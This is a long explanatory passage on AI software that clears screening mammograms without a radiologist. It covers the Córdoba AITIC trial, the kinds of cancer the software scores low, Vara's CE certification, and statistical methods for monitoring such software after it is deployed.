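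By contrast, the simulation had predicted that recalls would fall by about 17% with either kind of image, because it reused the decisions of radiologists who had read without AI. The designs differed in other ways too, but the simulation's automatic recalls cannot explain the predicted fall, because they could only have raised its recall rate.

Although the strategy failed the test, it found 30 more cancers and caused 192 more false recalls, or about six false recalls for each additional cancer. That would be worthwhile even if a missed cancer counted for much less than the 111 false recalls assumed earlier.

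The benefit of finding more cancers depends on which cancers they were. The AI strategy found 174 invasive cancers compared with 158 (10.1% more), and 54 carcinomas in situ compared with 40 (35% more). Nearly half of the net gain was in carcinomas in situ, which had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. The strategy also found a higher proportion of small, low-grade invasive cancers and of invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. As in the German study, some of the gain may therefore be overdiagnosis.

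### Losses from closing, gains from reading

The two strategies together found 252 cancers. Of these, 174 were found by both, 24 by the standard strategy alone, and 54 by the AI strategy alone. Of the 24 that the AI strategy missed, 11 were in exams that the software had cleared without a radiologist, and most of these were subtle cases. The other 13 were in exams that radiologists had read with AI support and cleared.

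ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares 11 cancers missed with Transpara to 54 missed without it. AI-supported readers missed another 13 under the AI strategy, so the fair comparison is 24 to 54.

If AI had cleared the same exams and the standard readers' decisions had stood for the rest, the programme would have found 187 cancers instead of 198, a loss of 5.6%. This estimate is based on only 11 lost cancers, so the true loss could be anywhere from about 3% to 10%. Rule-out alone would therefore not have shown noninferiority in detection under the trial's own margin. AI-supported reading of the remaining exams raised the number of cancers found from 187 to 228, an increase of 22%.

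The 11 lost cancers amount to 0.55 per 1,000 closed exams, about twice the limit of 0.27 in the earlier cost example. That limit applies if radiologists would recall 1% of healthy women with low-scoring exams. At the observed loss, closing exams would break even only if radiologists would recall about 4% of these women. That is nearly the false recall rate for all exams in Córdoba, and the rate among low-scoring exams is almost certainly lower.

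Tests on past mammograms had predicted this loss fairly well. In the Norwegian archive, using the same generation of the software to clear exams scored 1 to 7 without a radiologist would have missed 4.4% of screen-detected cancers. Version 2.1 would have missed about a third as many in that archive, so a programme using it might miss fewer cancers than AITIC did.

#### Where the extra cancers came from

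The gain is harder to explain than the loss. On the exams with scores of 8 to 10, AI-supported readers found 54 cancers that the standard readers had missed, and missed 13 that the standard readers had found. Radiologists often disagree about difficult exams, so another pair of readings would have found some new cancers even without AI. Such disagreement should also cause a similar number of misses, so it accounts for roughly 13 of the 54 cancers and leaves about 41 unexplained.

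The software's marks probably account for many of them. The shorter list may also have made radiologists more willing to recall. Among the 11,384 exams they read, about 21 per 1,000 contained a cancer that one of the strategies found, compared with 8 per 1,000 in the whole trial. They recalled 15% of these women. Separating the two effects would have required radiologists to read the short list without AI.

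The whole increase in recalls came from the exams that people still read, and the net increase of 222 understates how many recalls the AI-supported readers added. If the standard readers recalled about 1% of the women whose exams AI cleared, as in the German control group, clearing those exams avoided about 200 recalls. The AI-supported readers must then have added more than 400.

Results from the same unit a year earlier support this explanation. From March 2021 to March 2022, two radiologists read every exam with AI support, so AI cleared none on its own. Elías-Cabot and colleagues compared 11,998 women from that year with 11,998 similar women from the year before. Recall rose from 5.4% to 6.1%, the same 0.7-point increase as in AITIC.

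Cancer detection rose from 5.8 to 9.0 per 1,000, a much larger increase than in AITIC. This increase is less reliable than AITIC's because the comparison year began in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. If women had to wait longer for their next screen, their cancers had more time to grow.

During the year of AI support, the software rated 7,917 exams as low-risk, and radiologists found cancer in one of them. At the rate in AITIC, they would have found about four. Chance could explain the difference, but so could the AI's influence on the readers. Radiologists in the earlier study could see the software's findings, and a lack of marks may have made them less alert. There were signs of the same effect in the German figures. Researchers estimating how many cancers would be missed if AI cleared exams without a radiologist should therefore use readers who haven't seen the AI's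 assessment, as AITIC did.

### Opposite results for two kinds of image

The trial included 17,333 two-dimensional exams and 13,968 tomosynthesis exams. Detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recall by 1.3 percentage points with two-dimensional mammography, but neither changed much with tomosynthesis. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* calls the results consistent across the two, which is true only of the reduction in readings.

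The published rates and counts allow a rough breakdown:

| Change compared with standard reading | Two-dimensional | Tomosynthesis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers lost by closing exams | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Net gain from AI-supported reading | about 30 | about 11 | 41 |
| Overall gain in cancers found | about 28 | about 2 | 30 |
| Additional recalls | about 225 | close to 0 | 222 |

Radiologists with AI support found more cancers in the tomosynthesis exams they read, but clearing the other exams without a radiologist offset most of that gain. The overall detection rate for tomosynthesis therefore stayed stable.

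The AI missed about one cancer per 1,000 tomosynthesis exams it cleared, compared with one per 5,400 two-dimensional exams. If the true rates were equal, a split of the 11 cancers this uneven would occur by chance about one time in 35. Differences between the women are a less likely explanation, since ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs* describes them as randomly assigned to one type of machine. The difference may arise because tomosynthesis lets radiologists see subtle cancers that the software does not yet recognise. The trial team called for more research on how AI performs with tomosynthesis images.

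Evidence on AI-supported reading of tomosynthesis is mixed. In the earlier Córdoba study, detection rose by 3.8 per 1,000 with tomosynthesis and by 2.4 with two-dimensional images, but AITIC showed the reverse pattern. Ambinder and colleagues compared tomosynthesis screening before and after Transpara became available at an American centre where one radiologist reads each exam. They found no significant benefit, according to AuntMinnie's *AI mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study*.

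#### How much time each would save

The registry entry describes a plan to measure workload in hours, by timing 500 cases under each strategy, but the published workload figure is based on the number of readings. The average times from the 2021 simulation allow a rough conversion to hours, although they probably overstate the time saved, because closed exams tend to be quicker to read.

Closing about 9,150 tomosynthesis exams would have saved around 325 hours of reading, with almost no additional recalls. Closing about 10,760 two-dimensional exams would have saved about 150 hours but led to 225 additional recalls. If each recall takes an hour of a radiologist's time, as the Norwegian researchers assumed, those recalls would have taken 75 hours more than the strategy saved. The strategy would save time on two-dimensional screening only if a recall took less than about 40 minutes.

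For a programme short of radiologists, AI clearance is thus more attractive for tomosynthesis exams, but those are also the exams in which it missed the most cancers in this trial.

### Every woman still had two readers

The standard readers saw all 31,301 exams, including the 19,917 that the AI closed, so no woman in AITIC depended on the AI alone. They recalled the 11 women whose cancers were in closed exams.

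Like any paired trial, AITIC can't compare interval cancers between the two strategies. Standard reading found 79% of the 252 known cancers and the AI strategy found 90%, but both percentages overstate sensitivity because the 252 include no interval cancers.

If no radiologist had seen the closed exams, and all 11 cancers in them had surfaced before the next screen, there would have been 0.35 more interval cancers per 1,000 women. AI-supported reading found 41 additional cancers in the other exams, which might have prevented more interval cancers than that. That depends on how many of the 41 would otherwise have surfaced within two years, and some of the slow-growing ones would not have.

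The Swedish MASAI trial did compare interval cancers between separate groups, and the rate was lower with AI. But one radiologist still read each low-risk exam (ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*), so the trial doesn't show how clearing exams without a radiologist affects interval cancers either.

Radiology Business quotes the Córdoba team as saying that programmes would need automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI's performance before using its strategy routinely. When the results came out in March 2026, ScreenPoint Medical stated that Transpara's European certificate and American clearance covered it only as an aid to a physician reading the exam. Using it to close exams without a human reader was still investigational.

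## Which cancers AI would have closed as normal

In Córdoba, the AI closed exams with 11 cancers as normal. Most of the cancers were subtle, and nine were on tomosynthesis. The harm from missing a cancer depends on the tumour. Doctors may be able to treat a slow-growing cancer of a few millimetres just as well after the next screen, but an aggressive one may have spread by then. Reviews of archived exams report the size, grade and appearance of cancers that the AI scored low.

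### Cancers that closing an exam would and would not lose

A programme that closed low-scoring exams would lose far fewer cancers than those exams contain, because many of these cancers are ones radiologists don't find either. In the archive of a million Norwegian exams, Hovda and colleagues found 732 cancers among the 70% that version 2.8 of Vara's software scored lowest. Radiologists had found 107 of these at screening, and the other 625 were interval cancers, which they had not found.

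| Cancer in a low-scoring exam | Result if radiologists read the exam | Result if AI closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists would have found it | Recall and diagnosis | Normal result, so a later diagnosis |
| Nobody could see it on the mammogram | Normal result | Normal result |
| It became an interval cancer, and its signs are visible in hindsight | Normal result | Normal result |

Closing exams therefore adds missed cancers only when a programme's radiologists would have found them. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Zeng, Houssami and colleagues, 2024) reports that all 13 cancers with scores of 1 to 7 in the earlier Córdoba simulation, which used Transpara 1.6.0, were interval cancers. Reporting only that 13 cancers were missed would make closing those exams look harmful, although the radiologists had cleared the same women.

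Most interval cancers with low scores seem to have been invisible on the screening mammogram. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) reviewed the 429 Swedish interval cancers mentioned earlier and ran Transpara 1.5.0 on the mammograms taken before diagnosis. The median score was 6.7 for the 260 cancers that the reviewers could not see, 9.0 for the 113 that showed minimal signs and 9.7 for the 56 that the original readers had missed or misjudged. If the AI had closed exams with scores of 1 to 7, it would have closed more than half of those with invisible cancers but fewer than a quarter of those with visible signs. The pattern was similar in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, where 19 of the 46 interval cancers had scores of 1 to 7 and reviewers could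 see no sign of cancer in 12 of those 19.

Which cancers were found partly depended on who read the exam. For 40 of the 107 Norwegian cancers, one radiologist had seen nothing and the other had noted something probably benign. Another pair might have cleared some of those women and recalled some of the women who later had interval cancers. The number of cancers the radiologists found is still a fair estimate of how many detections would be lost, on average, if AI closed the exams.

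### Seven tumours in Malmö

Lång and colleagues described each of the seven screen-detected cancers that Transpara 1.4.0 scored 5 or lower in Malmö. All seven were invasive. Three were tubular carcinomas, a slow-growing type with an excellent outlook, and measured no more than 7 mm. Three others, two ductal and one lobular, measured 20 mm. One of these was grade 3, the highest grade, for tumours whose cells look most abnormal.

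Three breast radiologists who knew the diagnoses reviewed the images and judged six of the seven tumours clearly visible. All six appeared as spiculated masses, lumps with spikes radiating from the edge, which are a classic sign of cancer. The panel could not see the seventh, a 20 mm ductal cancer. The original readers had recalled that woman because of an enlarged lymph node.

Six of the seven women had dense breasts, but the team could not explain why the software had scored such visible tumours so low. The software scored all 11 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ above 5, as well as every cancer that appeared mainly as calcifications. It also gave high scores to 10 of the 11 lobular cancers, which can be hard to see. It gave low scores to three of the ten tubular cancers and four of the other 58 cancers, but with numbers this small the difference could be due to chance.

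### Larger series with newer software

The million-exam archive is large enough to show which kinds of tumour tend to get low AI scores. The next table covers invasive cancers that the Norwegian radiologists found, except those with no recorded appearance or grade.

| Appearance or grade | Cancers found | In the lowest-scoring 70% of exams |
|---|---|---|
| Spiculated mass | 2,021 | 18 (0.9%) |
| Other mass without calcifications | 819 | 26 (3.2%) |
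| Asymmetry | 709 | 29 (4.1%) |
| Distorted tissue | 160 | 7 (4.4%) |
| Mass with calcifications | 373 | 2 (0.5%) |
| Calcifications alone | 516 | 1 (0.2%) |
| Grade 1 | 1,389 | 29 (2.1%) |
| Grade 2 | 2,519 | 45 (1.8%) |
| Grade 3 | 994 | 15 (1.5%) |

An asymmetry is an area that looks denser in one breast than in the matching part of the other. Asymmetries and smooth masses are often harmless. If AI had closed 70% of exams, it would have missed asymmetries at more than four times the rate of spiculated masses. Malmö's six spiculated masses are therefore not typical of what a newer product misses, although 18 such tumours still scored low in Norway.

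Tumour grade made little difference to the score. The low-scoring cancers were somewhat smaller than those in the most suspicious 3% of exams, with a median of 10 mm compared with 13 mm, but 16 of the low-scoring cancers had spread to the lymph nodes. Seven were triple-negative, an aggressive type that lacks the hormone and HER2 receptors many drugs target.

Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2023) got a similar result with Transpara 1.7.0 in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*. They studied 949 cancers found at screening in Rogaland, Norway. Invasive cancers that scored below 10 had a median size of 11 mm, compared with 14 mm for those that scored 10, but 29% of each group were grade 3. Most of the cancers below 10 had scores of 8 or 9, so a programme would probably not have closed them as normal. Fifteen scored 5 or lower, and both radiologists had flagged ten of those.

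*Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* (Waugh, Evans and colleagues, 2023) also used Transpara 1.7.0, on women in Australia attending screening for the first time. Radiologists found 67 cancers, four of which scored below 10. One was a 15 mm grade 2 tumour with soft edges that scored 5, and only one of the two radiologists had flagged it. Another was a 29 mm grade 3 tumour, partly hidden in dense tissue, that scored 7. Both radiologists had recalled that woman, and her mammogram also showed enlarged lymph nodes in the armpit. A programme closing scores of 1 to 7, as in Córdoba, would have given her a normal result.

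*Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* (Mathur, McNally and colleagues, 2025) examined tomosynthesis findings in the United States that had led to a biopsy. Transpara 1.7.1 rated two of the 39 cancers as low-risk. About three quarters of all findings were calcifications, which the software usually handles well, so the series may understate how often the software misses masses and asymmetries.

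### What the software lacked

Radiologists can compare a mammogram with the woman's previous one, which version 1.7 of Transpara could not do. A small, smooth mass may look harmless until a radiologist sees that it was not there two years before. This limitation explains many of the low scores in Rogaland. In Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2024), *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, four radiologists reviewed 24 screen-detected cancers with scores of 1 to 7. Fourteen were new since the earlier mammogram, and five were asymmetries that had been developing.

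The reviewers judged only five of the 24 cancers suspicious enough to count as clear errors by the software. They rated another 14 as probably benign, but in Norway that rating is enough to send an exam to consensus. So most of the 24 were faint findings that a radiologist would still have raised for discussion.

It is uncertain whether giving the software earlier images would help. In the Norwegian tomosynthesis study by Moshina and colleagues, earlier exams did not significantly improve the ranking. They could not have helped with the Australian cancers, because those women had never been screened in the programme before. Waugh and colleagues said the software misjudged the 29 mm tumour because it did not take the enlarged lymph nodes into account. An enlarged node also led the Malmö radiologists to the one cancer that did not show in the breast.

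Dense tissue is a less consistent explanation than the Malmö cases suggest. In Rogaland, 18 of the 24 low-scoring cancers were in the two least dense of four categories, where radiologists usually see tumours well. All 59 cancers that radiologists found in the densest breasts scored 10. Density seems to matter more in a Korean study by Woo and colleagues, which tested Lunit's software on 1,097 invasive cancers. The software missed 154, and AuntMinnie reports that 95 of these were actionable, meaning that a radiologist could have acted on what the mammogram showed. The researchers attributed 56 of the 95 to dense tissue, 22 to a position outside the main glandular area, 12 to distorted tissue and 5 to faint calcifications. But Applied Radiation Oncology's *Study Reveals Key Traits of Breast Cancers Often Missed by AI Tools* notes that more than 70% of the women had dense breasts. Many of the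 misses would therefore have been in dense breasts even if density played no part.

The Korean miss rate of 14% is also far higher than in most rule-out simulations. The software was probably set to separate suspicious exams from the rest. If so, many of the 154 cancers would have scored too high for a programme to close them as normal.

#### Whether an update finds the same tumours

Mathur and colleagues reported their two low-scoring cancers to ScreenPoint, and version 2.1.0 of Transpara identified one of them. Lång and colleagues did not rerun the seven Malmö cases on a newer version, although one existed when they published. Zeng and colleagues found fewer missed cancers in studies of Transpara 1.6 and 1.7 than in the Malmö study of version 1.4, but those studies examined different groups of women.

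The best evidence is the Norwegian comparison of versions 1.7 and 2.1 described earlier. The newer version recognised most of the tumours that the older one had rated lowest, but a few other tumours lost their top score, so a programme can't assume that an update will find every cancer the previous version found.

### Slow-growing cancers and visible ones

Some of the cancers that AI would close as normal might never have harmed the woman. Lång and colleagues pointed out that missing a small tubular cancer is not necessarily a drawback if finding it would have been overdiagnosis. Surgery does not benefit a woman whose tumour would never have caused symptoms, and if a tumour grows very slowly, finding it two years later may do little harm.

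This argument works for three of the seven cancers in Malmö, but the other four amount to 0.8 per 1,000 closed exams, about three times the limit of 0.27 in the earlier cost example. In Córdoba, about half of the 11 lost cancers would have to be harmless to bring the loss below that limit.

The software does not selectively close harmless cancers. In the large Norwegian series, it gave low scores to about the same share of grade 1 and grade 3 tumours. It also gave low scores to 1.5% of ductal carcinomas in situ, the early form most associated with overdiagnosis, and 1.8% of invasive cancers. Closing low-scoring exams would therefore do little to reduce overdiagnosis, and Lång and colleagues warned that their software's sensitivity to in situ cancers might add to it.

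Some of the cancers AI would have closed as normal are aggressive even when they are small. Lehnen and colleagues list three invasive cancers from their German unit that had neither oestrogen receptors nor HER2 and scored 2, 6 and 7. Two were grade 3. None had reached the lymph nodes, so early diagnosis could matter a great deal for these women. Se Eun Song, one of the Korean researchers, told RSNA that missing early-stage disease can have critical consequences. A tumour's small size is a weak reason to tolerate missing it, because the purpose of screening is to find tumours while they are small.

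The other objection is that some of the tumours were visible to radiologists. For 12 of the 107 low-scoring cancers in Norway, both radiologists had recorded at least intermediate suspicion. Hovda and colleagues conceded that the software should most likely have scored these higher. After reviewing the Rogaland cases, Koch and colleagues warned that AI working without a human reader could miss cancers that would be unacceptable for a radiologist to miss. A programme could hardly justify the harm to a woman whose 29 mm tumour was missed by pointing to slow-growing cancers in other women.

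Such cases are rare with newer software. At the Norwegian team's 70% closure rate, AI would have closed about 712,000 exams. The 15 known grade 3 cancers among them amount to one in about 47,000. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how often two radiologists make the same kind of mistake.

### What two radiologists miss

Radiologists also overlook visible tumours, including spiculated ones. *Cancers not detected in one-view breast tomosynthesis screening* reviews cancers from the Malmö trial that supplied Lång and colleagues' mammograms. Radiologists reading the tomosynthesis images missed 22 cancers that were visible in hindsight. Nine of these were spiculated, and only eight were in dense breasts. Both AI and radiologists also miss cancers that appear as distorted tissue. These make up between 12% and 45% of missed breast cancers, according to *Why we still miss breast cancers*.

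Of the 429 women with interval cancers in the Swedish review, 35 had died of the disease or had cancer that had spread to other organs. Reviewers could see at least minimal signs on the earlier mammograms of 15 of these women, and judged that the readers had missed or misinterpreted seven of the cancers. Readers had cleared one 57-year-old woman at two successive double-read screens despite a growing mass with blurred edges. Fourteen months after the second screen, she had a 12 cm tumour that had spread. Transpara had given the second mammogram a score of 10 and marked the correct location.

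Waugh and colleagues' series allows the radiologists' misses to be compared with the software's in the same group of women. The radiologists missed five visible cancers that later became interval cancers, and all five had AI scores of 10. At diagnosis they measured 21 to 70 mm, and three were grade 3. On these cases alone, the radiologists' errors look at least as serious as the software's, but the sizes are not directly comparable because the interval cancers had months to grow before they were measured.

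van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, avoided that problem by measuring the tumours on the mammograms themselves. They selected 15 cancers that Lunit's software had missed and 11 that at least one human reader had missed but the software had flagged. The median size was 9 mm for the software's misses and 21 mm for the human ones. Fourteen radiologists then rated all 26 without knowing the outcome of the original readings. They considered a cancer very likely in 20% of their ratings of the software's misses, compared with 33% of their ratings of the human misses.

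This suggests that the software's mistakes were more understandable, but the comparison was with single readers. Under double reading, a second radiologist might have caught some of the larger tumours. The team also counted any score below 10% as a miss by the software, while the Danish simulation with Lunit's product closed only exams scoring below about 3.4%. Some of the 15 cancers might therefore have gone to a radiologist under rule-out.

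The cancers that radiologists miss are a poor argument for rule-out alone, because radiologists would still miss them and the software would miss others. They are a better argument for a design in which AI also helps radiologists find more cancers, such as one with a safety net.

Even with help from AI, radiologists would find only some of the cancers they now miss. Koch and colleagues reviewed 120 Norwegian interval cancers with an AI score of 10. In 25 of them, the software had marked the right place and the reviewers could see either an obvious abnormality or a subtle but significant sign. In most of the other correctly marked places, a radiologist would have seen little reason to recall the woman.

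### How far a closed cancer would develop

Doctors treated the women after the original screen, so none of these series shows what stage the cancers would have reached if AI had cleared the mammograms and delayed diagnosis.

Growth rates make a large difference. If a tumour keeps its shape and its volume doubles every T days, its diameter after t days is:

**d = d₀ × 2^(t / 3T)**

Here d₀ is the starting diameter. A 7 mm tumour that doubles in volume every 600 days would measure about 9 mm at the next screen two years later, and the delay might matter little. A 20 mm tumour that doubles in volume every 100 days would reach 30 mm in about six months, and the woman might well notice it before her next invitation. These rates are illustrative, and size alone does not show when a cancer will spread.

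Interval cancers with low scores can't show how advanced an average closed cancer would become. They were probably more advanced than that, because slower-growing tumours were less likely to be diagnosed between screens. In the million-exam archive, interval cancers in the lowest-scoring 70% had a median size of 16 mm at diagnosis, 39% were grade 3 and 31% had reached the lymph nodes. Hovda and colleagues took this as a sign that many were fast-growing.

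Earlier exams give some evidence that cancers with low AI scores will score higher at the next screen. Koch and colleagues had the previous mammograms of 745 women whose cancers radiologists found at a later screen, and 180 of these women had scores of 1 to 5 on the earlier exam. About 93% of all the cancers scored 10 when radiologists found them, so most of these 180 women's scores must have risen sharply in between. But radiologists had cleared nearly all of the earlier exams too, and many of the tumours may not yet have been visible. A tumour that radiologists can see but AI scores low could score low again two years later.

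In AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Lång explained that the Swedish MASAI team is now reviewing its interval cancers to see which ones the readers missed and whether they were visible in hindsight. The team also plans to study the following screening round. Because a radiologist read every low-risk exam in the trial, the review can show which low-scoring cancers a single reader misses, but not how advanced the ones the radiologist caught would have become if nobody had read those exams.

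## The first European certificate and the monitoring behind it

On 2 September 2026, Vara (2026) announced that it had received a CE certificate for what it calls autonomous triage, in which AI reports clearly normal exams and no radiologist reads them. Since then, European screening programmes have been able to buy software certified for this use. Vara says its product is the first breast AI certified for it anywhere.

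The certificate covers only organised screening, so clinics can't use the mode for women with symptoms. At least one radiologist must still read each exam that the AI doesn't tag as normal, whereas two read each of those exams in the hypothetical PRAIM scenario. Vara (2025) had already obtained a certificate for its AI to act as an independent second reader. If a programme combined the two uses and the AI tagged 57% of exams as normal, as in PRAIM, one radiologist would read the other 43%. This would remove nearly 80% of the human readings that double reading requires, but PRAIM did not examine that combination.

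Vara's announcements don't give a closure rate for the new mode or an estimate of the cancers it would miss, both of which depend on the threshold.

Jonas Muff, Vara's chief executive, wrote in a company post that programmes would not adopt the mode "tomorrow", and national rules may not allow it. Reports by MedTech Dive, TechRepublic (*AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review*, 2026) and AuntMinnieEurope (*Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*) name no site using the mode and quote no radiologist from outside Vara.

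### What a notified body checks

A CE mark means that a medical device meets the European Union's safety and performance requirements for its stated purpose. Makers of most low-risk devices can declare this themselves. Vara's software is in Class IIb, which MedTech Dive describes as medium to high risk, so a notified body has to agree. Notified bodies are organisations that national authorities have approved to assess devices, and manufacturers pay them for the work. They examine the technical documentation, the clinical evidence and the company's quality system. A certificate from any of them is valid throughout the EU.

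Vara's certificate shows that an outside assessor accepted its case for closing exams in organised screening. It does not show that the mode finds as many cancers as double reading, and it does not oblige any programme to use it. Outsiders can't easily check the assessment. EU rules require a public summary of the clinical evidence for implants and Class III devices, the highest class, but not for Class IIb software. According to The Next Web, Vara has not named the notified body that did the assessment.

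The software first received a Class IIb certificate in September 2019, according to the University of Lübeck, long before Vara could offer it for closing exams.

### A study of a different use

Vara calls PRAIM "an important evidence base" for the certificate. The Next Web correctly objects that PRAIM tested AI-supported reading, not the use that Vara can now sell. Vara's *Autonomous AI for European Breast Screening* claims that PRAIM demonstrates the safety of AI as an independent reader, but the study does not support this claim because AI never replaced a reader in it.

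The same article makes a smaller error in reporting that the figure of 461,818 women, which Vara uses, does not appear in the PRAIM paper. Eisemann and colleagues give it there as the number of women analysed, and their public dataset contains the same number of cases.

In PRAIM, radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 exams tagged as normal across both groups, or 0.17 per 1,000. That rate is still relevant to closing exams without a radiologist. The Córdoba trial, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, did test closing exams prospectively, but with another company's software.

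PRAIM also covered only two-dimensional mammograms. Vara is also certified for tomosynthesis, but the company did not specify in its announcement whether autonomous triage includes it. Vara updated the product ten times during PRAIM, from version 1.0.5 to 2.6.2, and has released newer versions since. Any study of such a product soon goes out of date, which is one reason to monitor it in use.

### How ATMON works

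Vara credits the certificate largely to its monitoring system, ATMON, short for Autonomous-Triage Monitoring. ATMON sets an operating point for each site, then tracks changes in mammography equipment, the health of the computer system, daily performance signals, and cancer detection and recall rates. If these move outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full radiologist reading. Vara runs ATMON itself, adjusts the thresholds, and reports its findings and decisions to customers in review sessions. The company has not published the limits or how large a fault would have to be to exceed them.

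*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* shows why each site needs its own threshold. Google's software ran in the background at 12 London sites, without affecting women's care. The team had set the thresholds on mammograms from about 2016 and began the live test in late 2023. In roughly the first two weeks, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one of the two screening services and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After the team raised the thresholds, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. New equipment was one likely cause of the high initial rates. In the team's older data, the software had recalled 6.3% of women examined on one type of machine and 10.9% on a newer type from the same manufacturer.

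Muff compares autonomous triage to an aircraft's autopilot, with ATMON alerting radiologists when they need to take back control. But a pilot's instruments show within seconds that the plane is off course, while a cancer in an exam closed without a radiologist may stay hidden for two years. Vara's seven years of monitoring don't solve this problem, because radiologists were still reading the exams, and their findings showed which low-scoring exams contained a visible cancer. A programme loses that information once radiologists stop reading those exams.

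Going back to full reading also takes staff. A site with 20,000 exams a year needs 40,000 readings under double reading, but only 17,200 if AI closes 57% of exams and two radiologists read the rest. If the site had reduced its staff to match, its radiologists would have more than twice as much to read. They might also need to reread the exams that the AI had closed before anyone noticed the fault, which would be about 2,850 exams if that took three months.

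### What one site could notice

A site of this size would close 11,400 exams a year. At PRAIM's rate of 0.17 per 1,000, about 1.9 of them would contain a cancer that radiologists would have found. Suppose a fault doubles that number to 3.9 and, unrealistically, the site learns of every such cancer immediately.

The site would still struggle to notice the doubling, because yearly counts vary by chance. It would see four or more closed cancers in about one year in eight at the normal rate, and two or fewer in one year in four at the doubled rate. It would need about five years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

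Adding up small excesses over time can help. Kundu (2025) applied one such method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, to mammography software. For this site, a suitable version starts with a total of zero and updates it each year:

**new total = max(0, old total + closed cancers − 3)**

The 3 lies between the normal and doubled rates, so the total tends to stay near zero when the software works and to climb when it doesn't. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches 2, there is a false alarm about every 18 years, and the site detects a doubling after 2.6 years on average. If it sounds at 3, there is a false alarm about every 43 years, but detection takes 3.5 years. *AIM-CU* (2025) describes a software tool that calculates this trade-off. False alarms matter more when a company monitors many sites. With 100 sites of this size, an alarm level of 2 would needlessly return five or six of them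 to full reading each year.

The site would learn of the cancers only later, when they turned up among the much more common interval cancers that radiologists would not have prevented. The site would have about ten of those interval cancers a year among its closed exams even if radiologists read them all, based on the rate in the lowest-scoring 70% of the million-exam Norwegian archive. If the number of cancers missed because of AI doubled, the total would rise from about 12 to 14 a year. One site would need about 21 years of data to detect that increase reliably.

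### Pooling sites

Sites can detect a shared fault much sooner if they combine their figures. The table uses the same assumptions, and the last row uses Vara's figure of at least 250,000 screenings a month. The third column assumes that every cancer a radiologist would have found in a closed exam is known at once. The fourth assumes that these cancers are mixed in with other interval cancers, and does not include the wait of up to two years for the diagnoses.

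| | Closed cancers expected per year | Data needed to detect a doubling, if known at once | Data needed, if mixed with interval cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 1.9 | 5 years | 21 years |
| 12 sites | 23 | 5 months | 21 months |
| All exams using Vara | 290 | 2 weeks | 7 weeks |

This works for faults that affect every site, such as a bad software update, but it hides local ones. If closed cancers doubled at only one of 12 sites, the yearly total would rise from 23 to 25, which would look like chance. Combining sites that use the same type of machine would make equipment problems easier to find. Even then, rare outcomes limit how finely the data can be divided. The team that tested Google's software in London estimated that measuring sensitivity in one subgroup to within five percentage points would take 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers. A site with 20,000 exams a year finds about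 124 among all its women.

Vara is well placed to pool results because it already receives data from many sites, but it has a commercial interest in keeping those sites on autonomous triage. The London team called for independent monitoring platforms, and some companies already offer them. Aival, for example, sells software that tracks deployed AI products and reports their performance separately for different patient groups and scanners.

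### Signals that arrive sooner

The closure rate can be calculated every day without cancer diagnoses. A site with 20,000 exams a year handles about 385 a week, and its weekly closure rate should usually stay within five percentage points of 57%, so a jump to 65% would soon stand out. DeepHealth, another maker of mammography software, similarly tracked the share of exams its product classed as suspicious. It found the share stable over a year and concluded that there had been no significant drift.

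The closure rate is useful for noticing a new machine or a badly set threshold, but a stable rate does not show that the software still recognises cancer. If the software suddenly gave a low score to every cancer that radiologists now find, the closure rate would rise by only about 0.6 percentage points, far less than its normal weekly variation.

ATMON also tracks the cancer detection rate, which would reveal that kind of failure but not a rise from two to four cancers a year in closed exams. Chance alone can move a site's yearly total of about 124 screen-detected cancers up or down by more than 20. If AI also helps radiologists find more cancers in the exams they read, total detection could rise even as more cancers are missed in closed exams.

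A more sensitive signal may be the number of cancers that score just above the threshold. In the Norwegian archive, closing the lowest-scoring 70% of exams would have lost 107 cancers, and the next 20% contained 316. Radiologists would still read the exams in that next group, so the programme would know about those cancers within weeks. If a growing share of cancers fell into this range, more would probably be scoring below the threshold too. Vara's descriptions of ATMON don't mention such a check.

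### Reading a random sample

A programme can measure what the AI misses by having radiologists read some of the closed exams. The sample should be random, and the readers should not know which exams are in it, since the normal tag may have made radiologists in PRAIM less alert. The programme could mix the sampled exams into the ordinary reading list without a tag, so that women in the sample would get the same double reading as before.

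Checking a sample of closed exams at a single site would find very few cancers. A 10% sample would be 1,140 exams a year, and about once every five years it would contain a cancer that radiologists could find. Detecting a doubling in the rate of these cancers would take a sample of more than 50,000 exams, which would require many sites to share the work.

Reading more of the exams just below the threshold would make the sample more efficient. In the Norwegian archive, 86 of the 107 cancers lost at a 70% closure rate were in the highest-scoring two sevenths of the closed exams. Sampling only from this group would reduce the number of exams needed by nearly two thirds. But it would miss a fault that gave obvious tumours very low scores, so the programme would still need a smaller random sample of the rest.

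Radiologists' disagreements with the AI would give an earlier but weaker warning. At the rate in PRAIM's control group, about 58 exams a year from the 10% sample would go to a consensus conference. Most would be false alarms, but a sharp rise in their number would be a reason to look more closely at the closed exams.

None of Vara's descriptions of ATMON mentions people reading a sample of the exams the AI closes. Reading 10% of them would lower the closure rate only from 57% to 51%, so radiologists would still be spared most of that work.

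### Linking closed exams to cancer registries

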